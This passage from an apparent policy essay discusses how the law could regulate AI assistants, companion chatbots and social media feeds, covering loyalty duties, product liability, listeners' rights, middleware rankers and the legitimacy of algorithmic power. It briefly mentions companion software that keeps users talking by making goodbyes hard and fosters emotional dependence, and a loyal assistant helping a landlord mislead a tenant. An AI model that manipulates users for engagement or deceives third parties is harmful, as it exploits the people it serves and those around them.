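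The bill is more useful for regulating AI companions, whose operators would have to take reasonably effective steps to prevent emotional dependence and to put a user's psychological well-being ahead of engagement or retention. As with Oregon's law, launch records could reveal violations. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026, and the North Carolina General Assembly tabled *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), which contained a similar duty.

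Loyalty to one user is easier to define than service to the public, because the user can often say what they want. Defining it gets harder when what the user wants is bad for them, as when a teenager asks for help skipping meals. Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect other people. A perfectly loyal assistant might help a landlord mislead a tenant, and a loyal feed might show an angry partisan as much outrage as they asked for. A duty of loyalty could therefore justify a rule against manipulating users, but not one meant to make politics less hostile.

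Balkin hoped the fiduciary model would also help regulation survive First Amendment challenges, since a state may punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets. Khan and Pozen doubted it would, and *Chiles v. Salazar* has since given them some support. Calling someone a professional doesn't let a state dictate one side of the advice they give. A duty not to exploit a user's confidences is more likely to survive a challenge.

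### Product safety

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes applying product liability to chatbots. Nobody thinks product liability censors the makers of cars or phone chargers. Under the model law, a provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Officials would not have to define a good assistant, because companies would decide how to prevent injuries. Companies would also have a financial reason to look for problems that no statute lists.

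However, unlike a charger that starts a fire, a chatbot usually harms people through what it tells them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. It said aeronautical charts were different. Other courts had treated those as products because pilots use them much like a compass.

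An assistant resembles the chart when it calculates a drug dose and the book when it discusses whether life has meaning. Software that prolongs conversations by making it hard to say goodbye doesn't closely resemble either, but a court could examine that design without deciding whether any opinion was dangerous.

The model law's liability clause doesn't draw these distinctions, and it is stricter than ordinary product liability because it doesn't require the injured person to prove a defect. It would also be stricter than libel law, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without fault. A company facing such a rule would probably refuse to answer many useful questions about medicine or mental health. A negligence rule would let the company answer more of them, because it would be liable only if it ignored a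 risk it should have known about.

West and colleagues offer another way to treat a feed as commerce. They argue that curation is "not expressive but predictive" and mostly serves to sell advertising, so courts should give it the weaker protection that commercial speech receives. But newspapers also choose stories that sell advertising, and a profit motive has never been enough to make their choices commercial speech. The theory might still help a state that failed to convince a court that feeds express nothing, because under it the state's law would face something close to intermediate scrutiny.

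### The rights of the audience

*Red Lion* put the rights of listeners above those of broadcasters. If the same priority applied to feeds, users would have a claim to see more than whatever keeps them scrolling. This argument has an advantage over the others because it doesn't depend on who owns the spectrum or how many companies there are. Pickard defends a version in which freedom of the press includes the public's access to varied and reliable information, and the government has a duty to secure that access.

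But listeners' rights also restrain governments. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because it cut them off from what other people were saying. Adults who want an engagement-ranked feed, or an assistant's blunt opinion about a president, have an interest in receiving it.

When every listener in a city received the same broadcast, they couldn't all have what they wanted, so there was some reason for a public body to choose for them. A feed can give local news to one user and comedy to another, so an official has less reason to choose for both. Audience rights therefore support requiring companies to offer users a choice more naturally than they support mandating what a product optimizes for, although this argument is weaker when the company hides the choice or the user is a child.

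### The case against any mandate

Samples and Matzko object more to the power that regulation would create than to any particular justification for it. Besides the cases of Shuler, Kennedy and Nixon, they describe how President Franklin Roosevelt tried to use a rule that was not about content. By 1940 only a quarter of newspapers supported Roosevelt, and newspapers owned about a third of radio stations. He asked the FCC's chairman when the commission would hold hearings on newspapers owning stations. The commission announced the hearings in March 1941 and stopped issuing FM licences to newspapers for more than two years.

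They see the same danger in proposals for a fairness rule online. A 2019 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have required large platforms to prove every two years that their moderation was politically neutral. A platform would have lost its protection under Section 230 unless four of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission agreed that it had. The supermajority was meant to reassure both parties, but it would have let any two commissioners block a company's legal protection. President Trump removed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, so the vote might no longer have required agreement from both parties.

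The bill was also harsher than the Fairness Doctrine, under which regulators presumed that a station had complied until a viewer produced evidence that it hadn't. Those regulators could judge a station's overall programming, but a personalized feed has no programming common to all its users. If a user chooses to follow 200 conservatives and no liberals, regulators enforcing a fairness rule must either ignore the imbalance or override the user's choice.

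Samples and Matzko conclude that advocates of a public interest standard should have to show that it won't impose new restrictions on speech. That is a reasonable demand for broad standards. But their history is mostly about officials who controlled licences and could decide what a vague term meant, so it is much less relevant to a rule that lets users turn off profiling.

In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller argues that a law that limits the reach of lawful speech because of its content faces the same constitutional problems as one that bans it, even though politicians often say they want to limit a post's reach without removing it. Platforms threatened with liability for amplifying harmful posts would also demote many harmless ones to be safe. Her argument leaves more room for rules that ignore content, such as a limit on how fast any post can spread, and for privacy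 and competition law.

### Letting users choose the ranker

Middleware would take the choice of objective away from both the platform and the government. A group at Stanford led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted the idea in 2020. The platform would still host the posts, but it would send the candidates for each user's feed to an outside service the user chooses, which would reorder them. One service might favor local news and another might use bridging. Bluesky already works somewhat like this.

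Keller supports the idea but has pointed out several problems. The hardest is privacy, because a ranker has to read posts by the user's friends, who never agreed to share them with it. When Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people through a personality quiz that only a few hundred thousand had installed.

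Cost is another problem. X considers about 1,700 candidate posts per visit. At that rate, a ranker with a million users who each opened the app ten times a day would have to score 17 billion candidates daily, though it could reuse some of the work. It would also need people who understood slurs and scams in many languages. If it sold advertising to pay for this, it would have the same reason to maximize visits as the platform it replaced.

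Running the ranker on the user's device would solve much of the privacy problem, since friends' posts would go no further than they do now. The browser extensions in the ranking experiments did something similar on desktop computers, but phone apps are much harder to modify. A law could require platforms to open their apps to such tools without dictating what the tools favor. Companies would object that they were losing their editorial judgment, and few users might switch. Roosevelt's use of ownership rules shows why even this law would need clear terms that gave officials no say over which rankers qualified.

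### Legitimate power over attention

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that companies that run feeds govern their users, because they shape how people can deal with one another. Good results aren't enough to justify this power. People subject to it can also ask what it is for, how the companies use it, and who gave them the right to it. A platform that replaced its engagement objective with a kinder one could better justify what it uses its power for, but it still couldn't say who gave it the right to that power.

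An elected legislature has a much better claim to authority than a company does, and it can add hearings and appeals. But its claim to regulate what people pay attention to is weaker than its claim to regulate roads or medicines. Voters judge politicians by what they read and hear, so politicians who control that information can influence the judgment meant to hold them accountable. This is a reason to let legislatures limit manipulation or open the market for ranking systems to competition, but not to let them decide which ideas deserve an audience.

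In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2023), Lazar adds that avoiding harm and protecting free speech are not enough, because anyone who runs a feed must distribute attention somehow and should be able to defend how they do it. Middleware spreads that duty among more people, some of whom will choose rankers that flatter them or never show them anyone who disagrees.

Lazar and colleagues have also proposed that AI agents could choose posts for people. A user could write "more about my town, and no diet videos", and the agent would read candidate posts and follow the instruction without needing years of behavioral data. The agent would control what the user sees, as the feed does now, and its maker would have chosen its objective. Loyalty to the user would matter more for an agent than for a feed, because a user who delegates all their reading can't easily notice what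 the agent leaves out.
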